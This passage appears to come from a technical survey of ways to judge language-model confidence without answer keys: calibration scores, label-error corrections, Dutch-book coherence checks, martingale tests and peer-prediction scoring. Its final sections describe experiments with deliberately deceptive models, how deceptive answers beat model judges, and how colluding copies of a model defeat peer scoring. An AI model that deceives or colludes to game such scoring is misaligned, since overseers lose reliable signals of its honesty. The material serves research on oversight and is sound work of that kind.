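Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, turn the shape of a trace into a probability. They average the token probabilities in each step and compare the resulting series with formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for describing how a quantity changes over time. A formula might require confidence to stay above 0.8 from the second step to the fifth, or to rise above 0.8 at some point. A robustness score ρ measures how clearly a trace satisfies the formula. For "always above 0.8", the usual score is the lowest confidence minus 0.8, so a dip to 0.7 gives −0.1. Two fitted numbers, α and β, convert the score:

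confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α × ρ + β))

A search through labelled answers finds the formulas that best separate right answers from wrong ones, and a small network adjusts their thresholds for each question. A weighted combination of the formulas gives a single confidence score for the whole answer. The patterns in wrong answers were more alike across four benchmarks than those in right answers, so signs of a wrong answer may generalize better to new subjects.

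The results show why ECE and the Brier score belong together. The table compares the method with self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own answer:

| Model and questions | ECE, temporal logic | ECE, self-evaluation | Brier score, temporal logic | Brier score, self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CLadder (causal reasoning) | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.172 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-8B, BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.052 | 0.197 | 0.224 | 0.217 |
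| Gemma 3 12B, SciQ (science) | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.245 | 0.059 |

On causal reasoning, temporal logic was clearly better by both measures. On BIG-Bench Hard, it cut ECE to about a quarter, but its Brier score was slightly worse. On the science questions, the ECEs were nearly equal, but its Brier score was four times as high and close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. Its confidences there can have done little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

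Mao and colleagues also compare their method with an existing probe called InternalInspector, but some of those figures cannot be right. One result pairs an ECE of 0.995 with a Brier score of 0.001, but with a Brier score that low, the ECE can be at most 0.032.

### Correcting for known label errors

With stand-in labels, even a perfect forecaster looks miscalibrated. Let e0 be the chance that a false claim gets the label 1, and e1 the chance that a true claim gets the label 0. If a claim is true with probability p, then:

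P(label 1) = p × (1 − e1) + (1 − p) × e0

If 20% of false claims are labeled 1 (e0 = 0.2) and 10% of true claims are labeled 0 (e1 = 0.1), claims that are true 80% of the time get the label 1 only 76% of the time, and claims that are true 99% of the time get it 89% of the time. Scoring against these labels would therefore push a calibrated model to report 0.76 instead of 0.8, and 0.89 instead of 0.99.

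If the error rates are known, a different score can remove this bias. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapted the method from research on training classifiers with wrong labels. Write S(p, 1) for the ordinary score of a confidence p if the claim is true and S(p, 0) if it is false. The corrected scores are:

Label 1: [(1 − e0) × S(p, 1) − e1 × S(p, 0)] ÷ (1 − e0 − e1)

Label 0: [(1 − e1) × S(p, 0) − e0 × S(p, 1)] ÷ (1 − e0 − e1)

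To see that the correction is unbiased, take a true claim. It gets the label 1 with probability 1 − e1 and the label 0 with probability e1. Weighting the two corrected scores by these probabilities gives, before the division:

(1 − e1)(1 − e0) × S(p, 1) − (1 − e1)e1 × S(p, 0) + e1(1 − e1) × S(p, 0) − e1e0 × S(p, 1)

The two terms with S(p, 0) cancel, leaving S(p, 1) multiplied by [(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e0e1], which equals 1 − e0 − e1. Dividing by 1 − e0 − e1 gives S(p, 1). For a false claim, the same steps with the labels swapped give S(p, 0).

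Take a confidence of 0.8 and the same error rates. The ordinary Brier loss is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The corrected losses are:

Label 1: (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64) ÷ 0.7 ≈ −0.046

Label 0: (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.04) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.811

If the claim is true, the average is 0.9 × (−0.046) + 0.1 × 0.811 = 0.04. If it is false, the average is 0.2 × (−0.046) + 0.8 × 0.811 = 0.64. An ordinary Brier loss is never negative, but a corrected loss can be, so only the average corrected loss is informative.

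Any strictly proper scoring rule remains strictly proper after the correction if the label and the forecaster's information are independent given the truth. But under the logarithmic score, a confidence of 1 on a claim with the label 1 gets a corrected loss of minus infinity whenever e1 is above zero. In their tests of this score, Liu, Wang and Chen replaced forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99.

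A similar correction works for the bins in ECE:

share true = (share with label 1 − e0) ÷ (1 − e0 − e1)

The 76% in the example becomes (0.76 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 80%. But dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the noise in each bin, which increases the upward bias of ECE.

### When the labels carry little information

The correction becomes unstable as e0 + e1 approaches 1. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows that at exactly 1, the label is independent of the truth. For example, a judge that approves 90% of all steps at random accepts 90% of true steps and 90% of false ones.

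The table shows what happens to a calibrated confidence of 0.8 when both error rates are equal. The last column gives the number of labels needed for the same precision as one perfect label:

| e0 and e1, each | Corrected loss, label 1 | Corrected loss, label 0 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.035 | 0.715 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.41 | 1.09 | 9.2 |
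| 0.4 | −1.16 | 1.84 | 39 |
| 0.45 | −2.66 | 3.34 | 156 |

Liu and Chen give no score at all when the estimated error rates add up to nearly 1.

Mistakes in the error rates also distort the average loss. If e1 is really 0.1 but someone enters 0.05, the average loss of a true claim in the earlier example doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this error, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong average more precise.

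Correcting a judge's verdicts adds little to a sample of expert labels when there is only one score to estimate. Suppose a model gives 500 steps a confidence of 0.8 each, and experts label 400 of them true. The Brier score computed directly from these labels has a standard error of 0.011. Using the labels to estimate the judge's error rates, and then correcting an unlimited number of its verdicts, would give a standard error of 0.012. The correction helps when the same pair of error rates can be used for many measurements. If the 500 steps are spread over ten depths, each depth has only 50 expert labels and a direct standard error of 0.034. The judge's corrected verdicts could give a much smaller standard error, as long as its error rates are the same at every depth.

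### Errors that depend on the claim

The error rates often differ between claims. In the earlier made-up example of labels from eight rollouts, a weak model's labels had an e0 of 0.34 and an e1 near zero on an easy question, but 0.08 and 0.43 on a hard one. A single pair of rates would be wrong for both questions. Estimating the rates separately for groups of similar claims helps, if each group has enough true and false claims with reliable labels.

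The correction is less accurate if the judge tends to accept the same false claims to which the model gives high confidence. Suppose e1 is 0.1, and the model gives 0.95 to half of the false claims and 0.3 to the other half. The judge accepts 40% of the first half and none of the second, so e0 is 0.2 on average. The true average Brier loss on the false claims is 0.50, but the corrected loss is 0.31. The correction hides part of the model's overconfidence because the labels are wrong most often where the model is most overconfident. A judge with similar training to the model is likely to cause this problem.

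Liu, Wang and Chen tested their method on 14 sets of human forecasts and trivia answers. They used other participants' reports as labels and to estimate those labels' error rates. The correlation between corrected and true Brier scores across participants was above 0.8 in nine sets. But the corrected scores were too low, rising by only 0.74 for each point of the true score. Mistakes shared among participants could produce this pattern, though Liu, Wang and Chen did not isolate the cause.

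When experts can label a random subset of the steps, there is a correction that needs no assumption about the judge's errors:

estimated loss = average loss against the judge's labels on all steps + average of (loss against the expert label − loss against the judge's label) on the subset

In the example with 500 expert labels, the estimate's standard error is 0.009, slightly lower than the 0.011 from the expert labels alone, and the improvement grows with the judge's accuracy. The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge shares all the model's mistakes, because the expert labels directly measure the effect of those mistakes. The method cannot be used for claims that no expert can check.

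## Checking confidences against one another

Even when nobody can check a claim, we can check whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another. If a model gives 0.7 to "the total is 96" and 0.5 to "the total is not 96", at least one of the numbers is wrong, whatever the total is. Confidences that obey the laws of probability are called coherent.

### Dutch books

We can measure the size of such a contradiction with bets. Suppose the model treats its confidences as fair prices. It will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the total is 96, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it isn't. A bettor sells the model both tickets for 1.20 and pays out 1, because exactly one of the claims is true. This guarantees the bettor a profit of 0.20, and a set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. If the two confidences added up to 0.8, the bettor would buy both tickets from the model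 instead.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that checking for a Dutch book is therefore a complete test of coherence. If no Dutch book exists, some probability distribution fits all the numbers, so no other coherence test on the same numbers can find a fault.

To find the best Dutch book, write pᵢ for the confidence in claim i, bᵢ for the bettor's stake on it (negative for selling), and yᵢ for its truth, 1 or 0. The guaranteed profit is:

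max over stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [min over possible outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (yᵢ − pᵢ)]

A computer can solve this as a linear program. The limit on the stakes keeps the profit finite. In the example, the bettor stakes 0.5 on each ticket and wins 0.10. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this profit also measures the distance to coherence. Here, both confidences have to move by 0.10, to 0.6 and 0.4.

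The tester has to specify which combinations of true and false claims are possible. Twenty unrelated claims have about a million combinations, so for a long trace it makes sense to test small groups of related claims. In mathematics, the test also has to be looser than strict coherence, which would require a confidence of 0 in 12 × 15 = 190 because that claim is false in every possible world. A practical test uses only the relations between claims, for example that a total cannot be both 96 and 104.

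### Checks for step claims

Five checks work well for the claims in a trace. The examples use the problem about James's cards, with a confidence of 0.9 in A ("32 water cards are left") and 0.7 in B ("the total is 96"):

| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(B) + P(not B) = 1 | "The total is not 96" must get 0.3 |
| Paraphrase | Same claim, same confidence | "James now has 96 cards" must get 0.7 |
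| Implication | If B implies C, P(B) ≤ P(C) | "The total is even" must get at least 0.7 |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | "A and B" must get between 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | If B given A gets 0.75, "A and B" must get 0.675 |

Another check is that a model's confidences in rival values for the same quantity should add up to no more than 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes asking a model for its confidence in its answer and in rival answers it generated, then dividing each confidence by their sum. If the model gives 0.8 to a total of 104 and, when asked separately, 0.8 to a total of 96, each ends up with 0.5. Answers with more coherent confidences were more often correct.

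Each question needs its own session. If the model sees the questions together, it can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up, so its answers are weak evidence of the confidence it would give to a single claim. The questions also have to be about the same event. If the model takes "is step 2 correct?" to mean "does it follow from step 1?", its answer may seem to contradict its confidence in the claim itself even when the two are consistent.

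Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, applied similar checks to two-step questions. They compared a reasoning model's confidence in its answer to the whole question with its confidence in the second step once it had the correct answer to the first. They expected confidence to be lower for the whole question, but it was higher in 31% of cases when measured by agreement among 16 sampled answers. The model's stated confidence was higher for the whole question in only 4.9% of cases, because nearly all stated confidences were close to 1. Stated confidence was much worse than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.559 against 0.825.

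Some of the 31% may be coherent. Suppose a model is asked where a film's director was born. It wrongly identifies the director as Anna and correctly recalls that she is from Rome, so it answers "Rome" every time. If it is then told that the director is Ben, whose birthplace it can't recall, its answers will vary. The two confidences are consistent because the second is conditional on Ben being the director, which the model had rated unlikely. A cleaner test would compare the model's confidence in "Ben directed the film" with its confidence in "Ben directed the film and was born in Lyon".

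### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

Forecasts are useful for finding out whether coherent models are also accurate, because the outcomes eventually arrive. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and had a language model write logically related ones. Their measure of inconsistency is the profit a bettor can guarantee against a market based on the logarithmic score. For a claim with confidence p and its negation with confidence q, it is:

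violation = −2 × log(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

Confidences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a statement and its negation score about 0.01 on this measure, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Confidences of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1. On the market questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 41% of the conditional-probability checks.

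The table shows how strongly a model's average violation correlated with its Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent models were less accurate:

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

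Much of this correlation may reflect general ability. Error rates on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, correlated with the Brier scores almost as strongly as the ten checks together (0.55 and 0.38). The conditional-probability check had a clearly stronger correlation than MMLU on both sets of questions. It is also the check closest to a reasoning trace, where each step depends on earlier ones. But Paleka and colleagues tested few models and left out any with a Brier score above 0.25, so the exact correlations may not hold for newer models.

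### Dutch books on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models with the full Dutch-book measure. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session and repeated the test for 100 pairs of stock and date.

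In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, which leaves a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.011.

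The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's 14 confidences coherent would require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by Brier score were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could affect the Brier scores but doesn't invalidate the test of coherence.

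The low figure for GPT-OSS-120B depends on the questions and the prompt. Adding questions that linked two stocks raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Some irrelevant remarks raised the profit about tenfold. One of the most harmful was a user's claim to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of about 70%. Asking about all 14 events in one session brought the profit almost to zero.

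The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single days two, five and ten years ahead, for which nobody can yet compute a Brier score. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008. These profits are comparable only when calculated for the same set of events, because adding an event can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

### A test over time

A reasoning trace allows another check, because a model can give its confidence in the same event at several points. Let y be 1 if the final answer will be right and 0 if it will be wrong. Let c₁ be the probability of y = 1 given the prefix so far, and c₂ the probability given a longer prefix. Averaging over all the ways in which the model might continue, the law of total expectation gives:

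average of c₂ = average of P(y = 1 | longer prefix) = P(y = 1 | prefix) = c₁

New reasoning can raise or lower the model's confidence, but the changes have to cancel on average. If the model's confidence is 0.6 at some prefix but averages 0.8 across many continuations of it, the numbers cannot all be right. If the later confidences are calibrated, the 0.6 was 0.2 too low. Confidences that meet this condition form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value.

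A single trace cannot show a violation, since a good argument should raise the confidence. Detecting one requires sampling several continuations from the same prefix or averaging over many questions. If the later confidences from ten continuations have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is about 0.06, so a gap of 0.2 between that average and the confidence at the prefix would be clear evidence.

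The larger CALIBER model's average confidence on obscure factual questions fell from 0.88 before reasoning to about 0.45 afterwards. This large violation shows, without an answer key, that at least one of the two averages was wrong.

The martingale rule applies only when the confidences at each step are about the same event. *The Cost of Reasoning* tracked a vision-language model's confidence in the answer it eventually gave, and found that this confidence rose at a similar rate whether the answer was right or wrong. This suggests that the rise is a poor indicator of correctness, but it doesn't violate the martingale rule. If a model starts with 0.25 on each of four options and ends up certain of one, its confidence in the option it chose always rises from 0.25 to 1. Its average confidence in any particular option may still be 0.25 at every stage.

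He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested many questions at once by fitting a line:

change in confidence = M × earlier confidence + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a proper forecaster it is zero, because the earlier confidence doesn't predict the change. If M is positive, high confidences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1, a confidence that starts 0.5 higher than another rises 0.05 more in one step.

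Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for opinions. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six trained to reason at length, showed the least entrenchment. Values of M further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions, but the researchers did not find this link for paper acceptance.

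GPT-4o, not the models themselves, provided the confidences in this test by reading each trace and estimating the probability after every step. It was instructed to use only the steps so far, but it received all of them at once. If the later steps influenced it, its early estimates would already lean towards its later ones, and M would be positive even without entrenchment. The slope M also doesn't detect a uniform change. If every confidence rises by 0.2, M is zero, so the average change is worth reporting too.

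### Coherent and wrong

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to each of 100 unrelated false claims and 0.1 to each of their negations. Every pair adds up to 1, so no Dutch book exists. If the model keeps the same numbers throughout its reasoning, it also passes the test over time. Yet its Brier score is 0.81, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. A model that always answers 0.5 also passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

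Passing the check therefore proves only that some possible set of beliefs would justify the numbers. If the confidences are incoherent, at least one must be wrong, and moving to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, always improves their average Brier score. For the earlier confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. This change lowers the average score from 0.17 to 0.16 if the claim is true, and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it is false.

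However, the guaranteed gain is small and applies only to the set as a whole. If the claim is true, lowering its confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 makes that forecast worse, though a larger improvement in the forecast for its negation makes up for it. Someone who cares only about the original claim has no guarantee of a better forecast.

### Whether more coherence improves accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tried a similar correction on forecasts. They asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to make them consistent with one another. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

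Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by training a second model to revise the forecasts. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast each question along with several related ones. The second model then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them before giving new probabilities. The table compares the revised forecasts with the originals on questions published after the second model's release, with some simpler methods for comparison:

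| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in implication violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation improved accuracy little or made it worse. The trained model did best, but its training rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes as well as coherence, so we can't attribute its 9.3% improvement to coherence alone. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. The reasoning may help the model identify which of two conflicting forecasts has better evidence, and this can't be determined from the numbers alone.

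A model can also be trained for coherence without any outcomes, and some methods choose labels for claims by how well the labels fit together. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones greatly reduced the drift.

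On all three tests, the trained model with five sample answers in its prompt had a lower ECE than the original model asked directly. On everyday knowledge, for example, its ECE was 0.067, compared with 0.107 for the original. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. With only one sample answer, however, the trained model's ECE on science questions was 0.194, worse than the original model's 0.125. The researchers conclude that reducing drift doesn't steadily improve calibration.

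Training a model for accuracy can also make it more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions. On Paleka and colleagues' checks, violations fell by 75% for conjunction, 67% for implication and 15% overall, but the model got worse on the negation check.

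## Scoring a model by how well it predicts its peers

Coherence checks can't catch a model that is consistently wrong, because they compare its confidences only with one another. Peer prediction instead scores a model by how well its report on a claim predicts other models' reports on the same claim, which doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true. How well this score measures accuracy depends mostly on whether the models make their mistakes independently.

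### Why paying for agreement isn't enough

The simplest scheme would pay two judges whenever they agree. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why this discourages people from reporting anything unexpected. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to have a good one, with probability 0.54. If she is paid only for matching the next buyer's report, she will report a good experience.

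Their solution is to turn her report into a forecast of the next buyer's report, and to score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If she reports "good", the forecast gives "good" a probability of 0.71. If she reports "bad", it gives "good" 0.54, which is what she really expects after a bad experience. With the logarithmic score written so that higher is better, her expected payments are:

Report "bad": 0.54 × log 0.54 + 0.46 × log 0.46 ≈ −0.69

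Report "good": 0.54 × log 0.71 + 0.46 × log 0.29 ≈ −0.75

She now earns more by reporting honestly, even though her report will often disagree with the next one. The organiser does all the calculation, which requires knowing how common good products are and how often each kind pleases a buyer. The buyers have to share these beliefs, and their experiences have to be independent given the product's quality.

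### What a truthful equilibrium guarantees

Miller and colleagues prove that truth-telling is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, anyone who isn't should expect a lower score. But there can be other equilibria. If every buyer in the example always reports "good", each scores log 0.71 ≈ −0.34. A buyer who reported "bad" instead would score log 0.54 ≈ −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch. This equilibrium also gives buyers a higher score than honesty, which averages −0.63. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude in this way.

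Honest judges report what they believe, which may be false. If they all believe the same falsehood, they can report it and still receive the full reward.

Later mechanisms remove the reward for always giving the same report by using probabilities that reflect how the judges actually behave:

payment = log P(other's report | my report) − log P(other's report)

Judges who always report "good" now earn zero, because their reports are predictable. The average payment is the mutual information between the two reports, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) builds on a general theorem that processing a report cannot increase its mutual information with another. A judge therefore can't gain by misreporting what it believes, but some distortions don't lower its payment. For example, two models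 that both swap "true" and "false" on every claim earn as much as before.

### Getting the probabilities without a known prior

Two common methods don't require an organiser who knows all the probabilities. One is to use multi-task mechanisms, which give the same judges many similar questions and estimate the probabilities from their reports. In its simplest form, a mechanism called correlated agreement scores two judges by how often they agree on the same question minus how often their answers to two different questions match. Judges who always answer "true" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

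These scores can identify good human forecasters. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked people in 14 sets of forecasts with five multi-task mechanisms, including surrogate scoring rules, which correct a score for known label errors. They combined only the forecasts of the top 10% of people, or the top ten if that was more. The result was consistently more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts, and the choice of mechanism made no significant difference.

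If there is only one question, one can ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. This is the idea behind Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and people also earn points for accurate predictions. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida. Suppose people predict on average that 80% will answer Florida and 10% will answer Maine, but 60% actually answer Florida and 30% answer Maine. Florida scores log(0.6 ÷ 0.8) ≈ −0.29 and Maine scores log(0.3 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.10, so Maine scores higher even though fewer people chose it. This works because people who know about Maine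 also know that most others will say Florida. The method can't identify the right answer if nobody knows it.

### Two independent models and two copies

Suppose two models judge a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Each model reports "true" half the time, so the payment is log(0.68 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.31 when they agree and log(0.32 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −0.45 when they don't. On average, each earns:

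0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45 ≈ 0.07

Now replace them with two copies of one model that always give the same verdict. Each copy predicts the other perfectly and earns log(1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.69 on every claim, however often they are wrong:

| Accuracy of each model | Payment, independent models | Payment, copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.69 |
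| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Even partial copying can spoil the comparison. If two models with 80% accuracy share their judgements on half the claims and judge the rest independently, they score 0.25 on average, which is more than two independent models with 90% accuracy score.

Judges can also agree because they use the same shortcut. Kong and Schoenebeck describe graders who can look at an essay's length, its writing or its quality. Length is obvious to everyone but unrelated to quality. Graders judge writing correctly 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. If half the essays are long, half are well written and half are of good quality, the average payments are 0.69 for judging length, 0.22 for writing and 0.01 for quality, so graders earn most by judging length even though the organiser wants to know about quality. Models that judge reasoning steps could rely on confident wording or tidy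 formatting in the same way.

Kong and Schoenebeck's solution is to ask judges for their own view and for what less careful judges would report, and to pay more for information that takes more effort to get. This assumes that careful judges know what careless ones will think. The organiser must also know which kinds of information are more valuable, or have enough tasks to learn this from the reports.

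### How often language models share errors

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model (90.5%).

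Probability forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the correlation nearly unchanged, at 0.78. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which may be why peer scores worked so well on human forecasts. But part of any such correlation comes from the outcomes themselves. Two forecasters who each give heads a probability of 0.5 on the same coin toss will make identical errors without sharing any misconception, so shared misconceptions may not account for the whole 0.77.

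Models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. Replacing weak peers with stronger ones therefore reduces the number of errors but may increase the share that goes unnoticed.

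### Small experts and deceptive answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to free-text answers, including the reasoning in them. One model supplies the source answer, another supplies the target answer, and a third model, called the expert, tries to predict the target. The expert first reads three earlier questions with answers from both models. It then computes the probability of the exact text of the target answer, once with the source answer in its prompt and once without. The source's score is:

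log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer)

The roles rotate until every participant has served as the source for the others. The expert only has to predict one text from another, not solve the problem or decide who is right, so it can be much smaller than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on the probability of every combination of honest answers. No other equilibrium has a higher expected reward, though some can tie with it. The proof covers participants who distort their own answers, but not models that coordinate through a cue the expert can't see. Copies of a model can coordinate this way without intending to cheat.

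They also prove a version for agents with different priors, which is more realistic for models trained on different data. If the priors are independent draws from one distribution and don't differ too much, honesty is an approximate equilibrium in a large enough group. In such an equilibrium, nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by being dishonest. The theorem requires at least this many participants, and as many experts:

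(16 × B ÷ ε) × log(B ÷ ε + number of possible answers ÷ δ)

B limits how far the agents' log-probabilities can differ and how much one answer can reveal about another, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a true-or-false claim with B = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. The proof refers to a version that divides by ε², which would raise this to over 17,000. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, too few for this theorem to explain its success. Current models also share errors, which makes it doubtful that their priors are independent draws.

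Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains for that experiment. They damaged Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it without using any correct answers. A model with only 135 million parameters served as the expert. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered each question. The damaged model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. It recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

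This shows that the score can find honest answers among deceptive ones when most participants are honest, but not that peer prediction can make a model more accurate than it originally was. Qiu and colleagues note that the same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama.

In further tests, they compared the scores of honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Model judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the size of the expert. They argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends on the source, which means a misleading source does more damage to the expert's predictions and gets a lower score. The pattern wasn't entirely consistent, however. Depending on the pairing of expert and participant, the honest version scored higher on 44%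 to 81% of the questions.

The results were less encouraging when honest participants were not a majority. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion as an open problem.

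An honest answer can also be wrong, so they tested whether the scores predict correctness. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

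With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are often low even for useful scores, but this doesn't explain a negative one. When they averaged scores and accuracy over whole domains, the correlation varied by subject, from 0.80 for mathematics to 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. They recommend choosing the expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. A user without any known answers couldn't tell whether a given expert's scores were useful.

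### Does Peer-Predictive Self-Training follow the group?

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a related score to train several models together without labels. The models answer a question in turn, and each can read the answers before its own. The last answer serves as the group's answer. For each earlier response, they compute how much it raises the model's own probability of the group's answer:

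r = log P(group's answer | question, response) − log P(group's answer | question)

Each model then trains on its own response, with this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r ÷ 3))

They trained three small models for five rounds, with a new order in each round. The table gives the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Questions | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
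| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
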